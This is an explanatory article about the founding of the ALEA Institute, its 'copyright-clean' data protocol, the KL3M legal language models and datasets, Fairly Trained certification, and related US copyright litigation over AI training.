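# Michael Bommarito and the founding of the ALEA Institute

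## From 273 Ventures to a nonprofit: how the ALEA Institute was founded

The Institute for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI (ALEA) is a nonprofit organisation that releases language models, training data and software, mostly for legal, regulatory and financial work. Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz founded it around 2024. All three had earlier helped to found 273 Ventures, a legal technology company. The company built a family of language models called KL3M (pronounced "Clem") and later gave KL3M models to the institute. ALEA calls its training data "copyright-clean", meaning that a developer can use it without relying on a contested exception to copyright law.

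A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It gains most of its ability in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building it, when it processes an enormous number of documents and adjusts its internal settings to better predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers also measure their datasets in tokens, and 150 billion tokens are roughly a hundred billion words of English.

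Much of the text that developers use for this purpose comes from the web and belongs to somebody. When the owners sue in the United States, developers generally plead fair use, a defence that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. In *The KL3M Data Project*, the paper that presents ALEA's dataset, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) cite the uncertainty of that defence as a reason for their work. Judges and juries decide fair use case by case, so a win for one developer may be little help to the next, and the litigation is expensive. The founders add that a website's terms of use may forbid copying for AI training, so a developer who wins on copyright could still lose on breach of contract. They concede that lawyers have long disputed when such terms are enforceable.

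### The founders and their company

Michael Bommarito and Katz were already known in legal technology for testing successive versions of GPT, OpenAI's language model, on the American bar exam. Bommarito was chief executive of 273 Ventures. Stanford Law School describes him in its profile *Michael Bommarito* as a researcher, adjunct professor and serial entrepreneur who has published on predicting Supreme Court decisions and on measuring the size and complexity of US law. His wife, Jillian Bommarito, was the company's chief risk officer. She worked on both KL3M and its training data and oversaw the work of getting the model an outside certificate for that data, according to the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, who interviewed her for the podcast *LawNext*.

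Katz is a law professor at Illinois Tech's Chicago-Kent College of Law. Sources differ on his title at the company. VentureBeat (2024) called him chief strategy officer, and Ambrogi called him chief science officer. Legal IT Insider, in *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models*, gave only the initials CSO, which fit either title.

Katz's wife, Jessica Katz, was the fourth co-founder and vice president of training. The same four had founded LexPredict, a legal AI and consulting company that the law company Elevate bought in 2018. Jessica Katz's name does not appear on ALEA's 2025 paper, and it is unclear whether she helped set up the institute.

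Katz and Michael Bommarito started 273 Ventures in 2022 as a product studio and consultancy. Katz told VentureBeat that from the beginning the company had been "painstakingly collecting data that would be not problematic", mainly US government releases and old legal filings. "We weren't sure that you could do such a thing," he said of training a model without large amounts of copyrighted text. He thought it might work in law, finance and regulation, where a good deal of material carries no copyright.

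The first product to come out of this was the Kelvin Legal DataPack, a collection of more than 150 billion tokens of legal, regulatory and financial text. 273 Ventures launched it in August 2023 after about a year of unannounced work. Its sources included EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings, and PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system. Customers received commercial use rights, and Legal IT Insider described it as the first large-scale legal dataset to offer both those rights and clear provenance, a record of where each document came from and on what legal terms. The company also sold parts of the collection separately, including a set of contracts totaling nearly 20 billion tokens. Katz and Bommarito expected law firms to combine the data with their own documents and build their own models. Travers Smith, a British firm that had seen a demonstration,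 said it wanted to be among the first to try.

At the launch, Michael Bommarito said law firms needed to know that "the training data isn't going to bite them", and he asked what would happen if the comedian Sarah Silverman won her copyright suit against OpenAI. He promised that using the data could not breach a contract or infringe intellectual property. The 2025 paper singles out the same two risks, copyright and contract. 273 Ventures was therefore using ALEA's central principle before ALEA existed, as a reason for law firms to buy a product.

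KL3M followed in late February 2024. The name originally stood for Kelvin Legal Large Language Model, and the company trained it on an English-language part of the DataPack. VentureBeat put the training set at about 350 billion tokens, more than double the figure from the previous August. The collection had presumably grown, though a different counting method would also explain the gap. KL3M was a commercial product at this stage, but the company did not publish a price. Katz said that several law firms were already using the model but declined to name them, citing confidentiality.

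### The Fairly Trained certificate

On 20 March 2024 (Law360, *Accrediting Group Certifies 1st Large Language Model Trained On 'Clean' Data*, 2024), the nonprofit Fairly Trained announced that KL3M had passed its review. Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive, had founded the organisation earlier that year to certify AI models whose developers do not train on copyrighted work without a licence. *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* describes KL3M as the first large language model Fairly Trained had certified. When the organisation launched in January, people had often asked whether it could realistically hope to certify one.

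The conditions appear in Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*. Every item of training data must fall into one of four categories:

- material that a rights holder has supplied for training under a contract;
- material under an open licence that suits the use;
- material in the public domain worldwide;
- material that the developer owns outright.

The same conditions apply to any outside model that the developer builds on or uses to generate artificial training data. The developer must also have a robust process for checking what rights its data suppliers hold, and keep records of what went into each training run.

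Fairly Trained judges all this from a written submission, and may ask for further information. Applicants pay a submission fee and an annual certification fee, which range from $150 and $500 for the smallest organisations to $500 and $6,000 for the largest. Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate annually. The certificate is good evidence that 273 Ventures could account for its sources to an outside reviewer. It is weaker evidence about individual documents, because the published procedure does not require the reviewer to inspect the training files, and it does not measure how well the model performs. Fairly Trained did not say in its announcement which of the four categories KL3M's data fell into. Katz's account suggests the public domain, where the word "worldwide" could matter. He told VentureBeat that what counts as public domain varies dramatically by country, and that some British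 public bodies can claim Crown Copyright over what they produce.

Sources also differ slightly on which model earned the certificate. VentureBeat described two versions of KL3M, with 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). ALEA later credited a third version, with 520 million parameters. The *model card* (the page describing a published model) for that version, ALEA Institute's *kl3m-002-520m (Draft) Model* (2024), describes it as the first to obtain certification. Another card, ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-1.7b Model*, describes its model as "part of the first LLM family" to do so. Certification of the whole family fits best with Fairly Trained's own announcement, which names KL3M and gives no size.

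The certificate carried some weight in a larger argument because OpenAI had told a committee of the UK House of Lords earlier that year that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". KL3M showed that a small model for legal text could be trained without unlicensed work, which is roughly the scope that Katz had hoped for. This contradicts the broader claim that all models need such work, but it leaves open whether a leading general-purpose model does.

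### What the company gave

At some point in 2024, 273 Ventures transferred the models to the ALEA Institute. On the model cards for kl3m-002-520m and kl3m-003-1.7b, ALEA says that 273 Ventures developed and donated them. ALEA released the smaller model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, under CC-BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse, including commercial use, with credit to the source.

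The ALEA Institute notes on the kl3m-002-520m model card that the original data collection and training relied on software that 273 Ventures did not donate. Someone who downloads the model can therefore run it, study it and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from what the company donated. In response, ALEA promised to publish an improved dataset and the means to replicate it, and announced a similar model "with complete source and data replication" for the last quarter of 2024.

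It is unclear whether the Kelvin Legal DataPack itself was part of the gift. The card identifies a US-only portion of the DataPack as the model's training data but does not mention a transfer of the collection. Bommarito and colleagues later wrote that the KL3M Data Project was "originally known as the Kelvin Legal Large Language Model Dataset", which shows that the two are closely related but not who holds each of them. ALEA says it "believes" the US-only portion is entirely in the public domain, and that it chose a licence requiring credit for transparency, in case anyone later determines otherwise.

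The exact date of the donation is unknown. It most likely took place after Fairly Trained presented KL3M as a 273 Ventures product in March 2024 and before ALEA wrote the card, which predates the release planned for the fourth quarter. The card is dated 20 February 2024, but this probably refers to the model, since KL3M was originally released that month.

Michael Bommarito ran the company that made the gift, and all three founders have published under the name of the institute that received it. It is fairly common for a company to open up its work this way, and nothing suggests impropriety, but the donation was not an outside party's endorsement of ALEA.

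### What is known about the institute's founding

It is reasonably certain that the ALEA Institute was founded in 2024, but the exact date is not. *The Institute for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI (ALEA)*, an entry in the AI developer directory LLM Reference, gives 2024 as the founding year without a day or month. The entry is weak evidence because it lists no active models and no dated releases from ALEA. The institute's own activity is better evidence. Its earliest dated trace so far is the 23 August 2024 code repository for FOLIO, a free standard vocabulary of legal concepts that ALEA maintains. ALEA may have existed for some time before that.

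The main evidence for the institute's legal form is its founders' own description. Bommarito and colleagues call it "a non-profit" in a footnote about the cost of distributing data. In the United States, an organisation incorporates as a nonprofit under state law and applies separately to the federal tax authority for exemption. The footnote gives no details of either step, and the institute's state of registration, tax status, officers and any board members remain unknown.

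The source of ALEA's money is also unclear. The founders name no funder in the paper's acknowledgments, but what they do disclose suggests a small budget. ALEA keeps its raw data on a commercial cloud service under an arrangement that makes users pay for their own downloads. On the 2024 model card, it hoped to end those charges "as soon as we can obtain additional support". The charges were still in place in April 2025, when the founders wrote that they could not afford to cover them, although users in the same cloud region could get the data free and others could ask for help.

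It is also unclear how the three founders divided the work of setting up and running ALEA. The 2025 paper lists all three under the institute's name, without titles, and Stanford's profile of Michael Bommarito mentions his post at 273 Ventures but none at ALEA. The founders may have kept their roles from the company, with Michael Bommarito in charge and Jillian Bommarito responsible for legal risk, but neither source confirms or contradicts this.

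### "Ethical, legal, and sustainable"

The founders state their purpose most fully in the same paper, where they commit to "a more ethical, legal, and sustainable approach" to developing and using AI models. They use each of these three broad adjectives in a fairly particular way.

The founders use "legal" to mean that a developer has "positive legal rights and consent" to use the data. Before training begins, the developer should be able to identify a rule or licence that allows the use; having a defence ready is not enough. The standard covers contracts as well as copyright, and the founders want criteria that a developer can apply without waiting for a court. ALEA applies the standard through three tests for each source of data.

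"Ethical" refers mainly to the treatment of the people who wrote the text. Bommarito and colleagues say that language models' bias, toxicity and environmental impact deserve attention, but they consider it a more fundamental problem that developers took the data in questionable ways, often from people whose livelihoods the resulting systems may threaten. They complain that the field of AI ethics has concentrated on openness and alignment (making systems act on human values) at the expense of creators' rights. They think a market in licences and royalties would treat creators more ethically than current practice does. ALEA's own collection instead relies on material that the law or an existing licence already allows people to use. Most of its sources are government documents or other public domain material, but company filings from EDGAR supply more than half of the documents and over 70%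 of the estimated tokens. The founders class these filings as still under copyright, and hold that securities law and EDGAR's terms give the public sufficient rights to use them.

The founders never define "sustainable". They write of a "sustainable data ecosystem" that rests on rights and consent, and describe copyright and contract law as ways of balancing creators' interests against everyone else's. In this context, the word most likely describes an arrangement that can last because lawsuits do not threaten it and creators still have a reason to produce new work. The paper offers little support for an environmental reading.

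## What "copyright-clean" means: ALEA's three tests for training data

ALEA calls a source "copyright-clean" if it passes any one of the three tests in the KL3M Data Protocol, which Bommarito and colleagues published in April 2025. The first test is whether the material was free of copyright when it was created, the second is whether it has since entered the public domain, and the third is whether a licence gives the public enough freedom to train models on it.

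### Why the founders avoid fair use

The founders object to fair use partly because it is costly and unpredictable in American courts, and partly because the defence varies by country. They cite a count of more than forty countries, home to over a third of the world's population, that have fair use or "fair dealing", a related exception in Britain and many Commonwealth countries. Because the rules differ, a developer who wins in the United States may still lose elsewhere. The founders doubt that Congress will settle the matter, because a new statute would need support from both parties and probably changes to international copyright treaties. In 2025 they predicted that the ambiguity would last for years, and it remains twenty months later.

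Their second argument is the separate risk of a contract claim. The terms and licences on much of the web forbid automated collection, commercial use, redistribution or AI training, and Reddit, X and many news organisations have rewritten their terms to address AI.

Whether such a contract claim would survive a finding of fair use depends partly on preemption, the principle that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims covering the same ground. According to the founders, most scholars think copyright law should displace these claims, but judges have often disagreed. The founders cite a survey of 279 cases in which the most common approach was to let the contract claim stand. A contract also binds only those who accept it, so a developer whose software collected pages without anyone clicking "I agree" may argue that no contract exists. The contract risk is harder to estimate than the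 copyright risk and differs from one website to another.

### The three tests in order

The first test relies on two rules of US law. Section 105 of the Copyright Act denies copyright to works of the federal government, which include whatever federal employees write as part of their duties. The government edicts doctrine keeps statutes, judicial decisions and other law free of copyright. It dates to the Supreme Court's 1834 decision in *Wheaton v. Peters*, and the court applied it again in 2020 in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*. Nobody ever holds a copyright in a federal regulation, for example, because agency staff write it as part of their work.

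The founders generally skip the contract check for such material because, they argue, most contractual restrictions need a valid copyright behind them. This is in tension with their own argument that contract claims can survive without a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence on a database of telephone listings even though it assumed the database had no copyright protection. The risk of a contract claim is small with government websites, which exist largely to distribute what they publish.

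Material that fails the first test can pass the second if it has since entered the public domain, most simply through age. Recent editions of *Black's Law Dictionary* are under copyright, so the founders use the second edition, from 1910, whose copyright has expired. They point out that its definitions have been stable for centuries, though it doesn't cover law made after 1910. Patents pass because the US patent office publishes them as part of its bargain with the inventor and describes their text as "typically" free of copyright restrictions. An owner can also give up copyright, for example through CC0, a public domain dedication.

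The founders' reasoning is least convincing for the Federal Depository Library Program, which supplies government publications to libraries. A federal statute requires those libraries to make the publications available "for the free use of the general public". The founders take this to mean that otherwise copyrighted material may enter the public domain when it is included in the programme. But the statute's wording concerns access, and it does not obviously end a private author's copyright. This matters little, because the programme supplies less than 1% of ALEA's estimated tokens and much of its material is probably federal work that would pass the first test anyway.

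The third test is for material still under copyright. The founders read the licence or terms of use and consider five things:

- whether commercial use is allowed;
- whether users may create derivative works (new works based on the original);
- whether there is a share-alike condition, which would require those works to carry the same licence;
- whether a developer can reasonably give the credit required;
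- whether there is a ban on scraping, machine learning or AI training.

The *Official Journal of the European Union*, where the EU publishes its laws, passes this test. Under a 2011 European Commission decision, anyone may reuse the documents if they acknowledge the source. A developer can meet that condition for well over a million documents by crediting one institution.

### Creative Commons licences and Wikipedia

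Creative Commons is a nonprofit that publishes standard licences for authors who want to share their work. The founders use these licences to show how the protocol works.

| Licence | Main conditions | ALEA's ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | None | Always included | The owner has given up all rights |
| CC BY | Credit | Sometimes included | Depends on whether a developer can realistically give the credit |
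| CC BY-SA | Credit, share-alike | Always excluded | Developers would have to release their models on the same terms |
| CC BY-NC | Credit, no commercial use | Always excluded | Most language models have commercial uses |
| CC BY-ND | Credit, no derivative works | Always excluded | Models learn from the text and generate new text |
| Combinations, such as CC BY-NC-ND | Several of the above | Always excluded | The difficulties add up |

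The rulings on share-alike and no-derivatives licences depend on the contested claim that a model is legally a derivative of its training data. If that claim is wrong, ALEA is rejecting text it could lawfully use. Caution still makes sense for a dataset that others will build on, since losing some text is less serious than including a source that could affect every model trained on the data. ALEA's own dataset carries a CC BY licence and would pass the founders' rule, because users have only one organisation to credit.

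Wikipedia is the best-known source that fails. The founders say virtually all model developers have trained on it, and anyone can read and copy it for free. But its volunteers contribute under CC BY-SA. Because a page may combine many people's work, even the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, cannot change the terms on its own.

The founders asked the foundation how a developer could comply. It replied that many AI companies "may not be compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules" and that anyone reusing the text must follow the attribution and share-alike conditions. It added that providing "a general notice to customers would not be an adequate solution", because the notice would have to go to everyone with whom the developer shared the content. Jillian Bommarito published an account of the exchange in 2024, titled "Wikimedia Says No to LLM Training". The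 title goes further than the passages in the 2025 paper, where the foundation sets conditions for using the text but does not refuse permission.

The disagreement is mainly about how specific the credit has to be. A developer can easily state that a model was trained on Wikipedia, but crediting the articles behind a particular answer is much harder, and perhaps impossible, because a model contains no record of which documents shaped a given sentence. The founders considered matching a model's output against its training text, but expect this to be expensive and to produce false matches and missed ones. They concede that the foundation's interpretation "is not the final word", and say they left Wikipedia out because of the risk to people who use the data later.

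They also claim, more boldly, that developers who trained on Wikipedia are generally in breach of its licence, and that the breach would arguably persist even if training were fair use. The licence's wording counts against this. Version 4.0 of CC BY-SA does not apply where fair use or a similar exception covers the use, so the user need not meet its conditions. A developer who wins on fair use would therefore have a good defence to a claim under the Creative Commons licence, but might have none to a claim under a commercial website's terms of use. This makes the founders' contract argument stronger for sites like Reddit than for Wikipedia, their main example.

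### Where the label is weakest

Only three sources, which the founders call "a smaller set of datasets", enter the collection under the third test, but they account for most of the collection's tokens by the founders' own estimates.

| Legal basis | Sources | Share of estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Court decisions and dockets, federal laws and regulations, government documents and websites | 11.7% |
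| Test 2 | Patents, depository library publications | 6.6% |
| Tests 1 and 2 together | Court filings from the RECAP archive | 5.3% |
| Test 3 | Company filings (72.3%), EU Official Journal (3.9%), UK legislation (0.2%) | 76.4% |

These shares are approximate because the founders extrapolated them from a sample of about 58 million documents, but the gap between the third test and the others is too wide for the imprecision to matter much.

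Nearly three quarters of the text therefore depends on the founders' claim that the public has sufficient rights over company filings. They give this claim one line and a table entry, far less space than they give Wikipedia. Securities law obliges companies to publish information for investors, but that does not obviously give others a licence to copy it, and the companies may still own what they wrote. A filing can also contain dozens or even hundreds of attached documents, and the company may not hold the copyright in all of them.

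The practical danger is probably small. Companies do not normally sell their annual reports, so they would struggle to show that AI training had cost them any money. But the absence of market harm is a fair use argument, and the protocol is meant to make such arguments unnecessary.

Court filings raise a similar problem. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs RECAP, a public archive of documents from PACER. The founders justify including it by citing Section 105 and Free Law Project's CC0 dedication. Section 105 works well for what judges and court staff write, but neither ground clearly covers the complaints and briefs in the archive, because private lawyers are not federal employees and Free Law Project can give up only the rights it holds. The founders do not address this objection. Fair use may again be the better legal support. In *White v. West Publishing* (2014), a federal judge in New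 York relied on that defence in ruling that West and LexisNexis could include lawyers' briefs in their databases. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Regulations.gov, which the founders admit under Section 105 although companies and members of the public submit comments there.

The founders contradict themselves on UK legislation. In explaining the third test, they write that Britain's Open Government Licence and Open Justice Licence restrict computational analysis in ways that would complicate training. Yet they include UK legislation released under the Open Government Licence and describe that licence as compatible with CC BY. They most likely meant to criticise only the Open Justice Licence, which covers case law and is the only one of the two they cite at that point. The legal risk is slight because UK legislation supplies 0.2% of the tokens, but the slip suggests that the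 founders did not check every source with equal care.

They answer such doubts in general terms, conceding that "no approach can guarantee complete immunity" from legal challenges. They claim a substantial reduction in risk compared with commonly used training data, and that claim is convincing. A report that a company had to publish is a much safer source than a pirated novel, and ALEA records the source and legal status of each document. A cautious developer could drop everything admitted under the third test and still have about 320 billion tokens. The term "copyright-clean" suggests a stronger guarantee, which the evidence does not support for most of the text. It also doesn't cover other areas of law, such as data privacy, which the founders mention, so a court record full of personal details could pass all three tests.

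### What the courts have decided since April 2025

When the founders wrote their paper, no US appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training. They cited *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, which the developer had lost in the trial court, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which had survived an early motion to dismiss. Both cases have since progressed, and a third, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, has ended in a very large settlement.

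The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. The following summer Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 per book, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. A lawyer for the authors called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

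Alsup's ruling that training was fair use weakens the argument for avoiding reliance on that defence. The settlement strengthens the argument less than its size suggests, because Anthropic's liability came from how it had obtained the books. A developer that had bought its copies would have faced much less legal risk. The lawsuit better supports ALEA's practice of recording where each document came from.

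The developer also won in *Kadrey*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, and in June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use. The ruling also weakens the case for avoiding the defence, but only slightly, because Chhabria found that these authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence would often win, which supports the founders' warning that one developer's victory may not protect another.

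*ROSS* is the closest of the three to ALEA's own field, and it strengthens the founders' position. ROSS Intelligence was a start-up whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. It trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos, written by contractors, that matched questions with passages. The contractors based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to opinions on Westlaw, its research service. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of these headnotes, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original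 enough for copyright, and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. Claims Journal reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) that this was the first ruling of its kind by a US appeals court.

The facts fit ALEA's first test closely. The judicial opinions were not copyrighted, and Thomson Reuters did not claim they were. ROSS's copyright dispute was over the private editorial work added to them. A developer who trained on the opinions alone would have avoided that dispute.

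The ruling may matter less for chatbots, because ROSS's system returned existing passages rather than generating new text. Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the headnotes were also less creative than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner. But all the cases involve a dispute over how to assess harm to the market. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning is bad news for generative AI developers too. Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there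 are very few ways to express an idea.

Less than six months earlier, in April 2026, the same court held that the website UpCodes had probably shown fair use in republishing privately written technical standards that building codes have adopted. UpCodes copied the standards word for word, but the court favoured fair use because the site's purpose was to tell people what the law is, as the law firm Sterne Kessler explains in *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Both cases involved copying legal text for an online research service, and the opposite results show how much the defence depends on the facts.

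ROSS asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026. ROSS now plans to petition the Supreme Court, which accepts only a small fraction of petitions, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*. A win for ROSS would remove the founders' best precedent on copyright but would not settle their point about contracts. Thomson Reuters' original suit also accused ROSS of interfering with a contract, but the appeal did not include that claim.

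## What ALEA maintains and has released: data, models, software and a legal vocabulary

ALEA took over maintaining the models that 273 Ventures gave away. Maintaining such material means keeping it available at an affordable price, documenting it well enough for a stranger to use, correcting its errors and keeping it current. This last task is especially important for legal text, because a regulation can be repealed while its old wording stays in the dataset. ALEA's record is strongest on data and software and weakest on models, where the general-purpose successor it promised for late 2024 does not seem to have appeared.

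### The document collection

In early April 2025 the KL3M collection held 132.3 million documents in their original formats, which took up about 28 terabytes. Bommarito and colleagues had evaluated hundreds of sources and started with 16. Most of the material is legal or financial, but federal agencies write about many other subjects, so the collection also has food safety advice for cooking a turducken and a protocol for testing vitamins.

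The founders' table gives an extrapolated total of about 1.35 trillion tokens, though they advertise "trillions of tokens". They think the true figure is two to three times higher, including low-quality PDFs and XBRL, a machine-readable format for company accounts. Few developers would want to train on that material, so the lower figure is more useful. The founders also prepared a curated set of 579.8 billion tokens, ready for large-scale training.

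At that point, ALEA had only 85.7 million text versions for the collection's 132.3 million documents. Company filings made up nearly all of the gap, with about 30.5 million text versions for 74.1 million documents, or about 41%, compared with about 95% across the other sources. Filings also supply most of the tokens in the estimate, so it depends heavily on the source ALEA had processed least.

The collection contains unusually many long documents. The median document is only 1,855 tokens, but more than 200,000 exceed 100,000 tokens, and these are useful for teaching a model to follow a long text. ALEA also released material for later stages of training, such as question-and-answer pairs from agency websites and conversations from congressional hearings. A separate sample of more than 400,000 PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files lets developers test document-conversion software on realistic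 files.

### From a logging manual to training data

The founders illustrate their process with the *Northeastern Loggers' Handbook*, a 168-page government manual from 1951. ALEA's software first saves the original PDF in a structured file, along with the address it came from, its legal status and a cryptographic hash, which can be used to detect changes to the document. The file also keeps the library's catalogue details, including the subject heading and the government document number.

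In the second stage, the software extracts the text. For scanned pages this requires optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. The software saves the result in a new file that contains the storage address of the original. If better extraction software becomes available, ALEA can use that original to extract the text again.

The third stage converts the text into tokens and stores them in Parquet, a format that training software can read quickly. Each Parquet file refers to the text file, so a developer who finds a strange passage in the training data can trace it to the 1951 manual and check whether the error was in the original.

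If a court ruled against one of ALEA's sources, this would also let a developer identify the affected documents and drop them before training the next model, although that would not remove their influence from a model already trained.

The most convenient copies of the data are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, but the legal record is harder to reach from there. The institute describes one subset on a page titled ALEA Institute's *KL3M Data Project*. Each entry in that subset has an identifier, a source, a file format, the tokens and a quality score, but no field for legal status, so a user has to follow the identifier back to the original record. On the page, the institute gives only general information and promises details about the subset later. It also calls the data "fully compliant with copyright law and contractual terms", a stronger claim than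 the founders make in their paper, where they admit that they cannot guarantee immunity from legal challenges.

ALEA's quality scores mostly measure a text's form. One method compares features such as white space, capital letters and repetition with values from high-quality legal texts, and another compares the frequency of common words and formatting marks. These methods can catch a garbled scan, but a repealed regulation could score as well as one still in force. The founders list keeping up with changes in the law as future work.

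### What a free dataset costs

ALEA releases the data under CC BY and the processing software under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the code. Neither licence changes the terms on the underlying documents, so anyone who republishes the EU's *Official Journal* from the collection still has to credit the EU.

ALEA keeps the full collection in Amazon's cloud storage, where users pay for their own downloads ("requester pays"). The founders do not give a price. Amazon's standard rate for sending data out to the internet has been roughly nine cents per gigabyte, with discounts for volume, so a complete copy of the originals would cost about $2,500. That is trivial for a company training a large model but a significant expense for a student or a small legal aid group. Developers can avoid the charge by working inside Amazon's us-east-1 region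 or by using the subsets on Hugging Face. The subsets contain tokens instead of readable text, but ALEA's free tokenizer can convert them back to text.

### The donated models

The three donated models that ALEA documents most fully are small and date from late 2023 and early 2024. Their context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once, vary considerably.

| Model | Parameters | Design | Context window | Perplexity on Wiki, news and legal text |
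|---|---|---|---|---|
| kl3m-002-170m | 170 million | GPT-NeoX | 4,096 tokens | 19.58, 11.20, 2.31 |
| kl3m-002-520m | 520 million | Mixtral | 1,024 tokens | None published |
| kl3m-003-1.7b | 1.7 billion | GPT-NeoX | 8,192 tokens | 18.25, 9.61, 2.00 |

GPT-NeoX has a design close to that of OpenAI's GPT-3. Mixtral divides part of the network into "experts" and uses only some of them for each token, in this case two out of four. The ALEA Institute calls the 520-million-parameter model a draft, built as a step toward a larger Mixtral model, and recommends other models for production work. The larger model, described in ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-3.7b Model*, has 3.7 billion parameters, and 273 Ventures trained it in February and March 2024.

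Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 2 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The scores suggest that the models predict legal text far better than encyclopedia or news text, as expected from their training. The ALEA Institute says in *kl3m-170m Model* that the smallest model outperforms "many larger models" on legal text, but it does not name those models, give their scores, or identify the legal test documents. Legal writing repeats a lot of standard wording, so a low score may partly reflect familiar boilerplate. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes comparisons with other developers' models unreliable.

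ALEA says these models, which are not chatbots, had little or no training in following instructions and are best used as a starting point for further training. It also suggests using them to answer basic regulatory questions, draft contracts and extract information into a structured format. The smallest runs in real time on a MacBook Air, which could appeal to a law firm that does not want to send documents to an outside company.

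The model cards for kl3m-002-170m and the 520-million-parameter version each describe their model as the first to receive Fairly Trained's certificate. The cards share much of their wording, so ALEA probably copied the claim from one to the other.

ALEA chose CC BY for the models as a precaution, although it believed their training text was in the public domain. The choice is consistent with that belief because a licence on a model's weights is separate from the legal status of its training text. The credit requirement helps people see which products are built on KL3M.

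ALEA's belief that the US-only portion of the Kelvin Legal DataPack was "100% public domain" may have been wrong by the founders' own later standard. The full DataPack included company filings, which the founders classed as copyrighted in 2025, and the smallest model's sample output suggests that the US-only portion did too. Given the heading "Governing Law", the model wrote that "the laws of the State of Delaware shall govern", which is typical of the private contracts that companies attach to their filings.

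### What happened to kl3m-004

The fully reproducible model that ALEA promised for late 2024 was to be part of a family called kl3m-004. ALEA released kl3m-004 tokenizers and at least one language model, but that model has a much narrower purpose. ALEA Institute's *kl3m 004 correction 001* describes a 478-million-parameter model that fixes typing, scanning and formatting errors. For example, it turns "Uni+ed 5tates" into "United States". It can handle only 512 tokens at a time. ALEA dates the model to 2024, so it may have met the deadline. A version with about 3 billion parameters was still "pending release" when ALEA wrote the model card.

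The correction model is useful for maintaining a collection full of old scans. ALEA trained it on artificial errors made with conventional software rather than another company's language model. It is unclear how much of the collection ALEA has corrected with the model.

ALEA moved on to kl3m-006 and kl3m-007, apparently in late 2025. ALEA Institute's *KL3M 170M, 6th Gen Model, 37K Checkpoint* comes closest to the earlier promise, because it names the training dataset, a sample of legal agreements, and gives detailed settings. This checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, had processed 14.55 billion tokens. ALEA Institute's *KL3M 500M Conservative, Step 100000* describes a larger model that had processed 8.32 billion tokens. ALEA released both under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence.

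These models look like research experiments. The institute reports measures of training stability for the smaller model and says this model writes fluent legal text, but it publishes no benchmark results for either model. Even the 14.55 billion tokens are only about 2.5% of the ready-made training set. ALEA does not appear to have published a model trained on the whole set, so it is hard to say how capable such a model could be.

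### Tokenizers for legal text

A tokenizer divides text into the units that a model reads. If it splits legal terms into many pieces, a long contract takes up more of the context window and costs more to process. *KL3M Tokenizers* (Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito, 2025) describes tokenizers designed to avoid this.

The founders used byte-pair encoding, a standard method that starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is large enough. Training on legal, financial and government documents makes their common terms more likely to become single tokens. They also added some tokens by hand, including the years from 1776 to 2050, Roman numerals and common legal citations. As a result, the main KL3M tokenizer encodes "EBITDA", a measure of company earnings, as one token, while the tokenizers for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama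 3 use three.

The founders report that their main tokenizer uses 9–17% fewer tokens than those two on specialised documents, but their figures support a slightly smaller reduction. On the US Code, the collection of federal statutes, the KL3M tokenizer needed 0.318 tokens per character and GPT-4o's needed 0.372. KL3M's therefore used about 14% fewer tokens, while 17% is how many more GPT-4o's used. Across all the test documents, KL3M's used about 8% fewer tokens on average, or roughly 2,200 fewer for a document of 100,000 characters.

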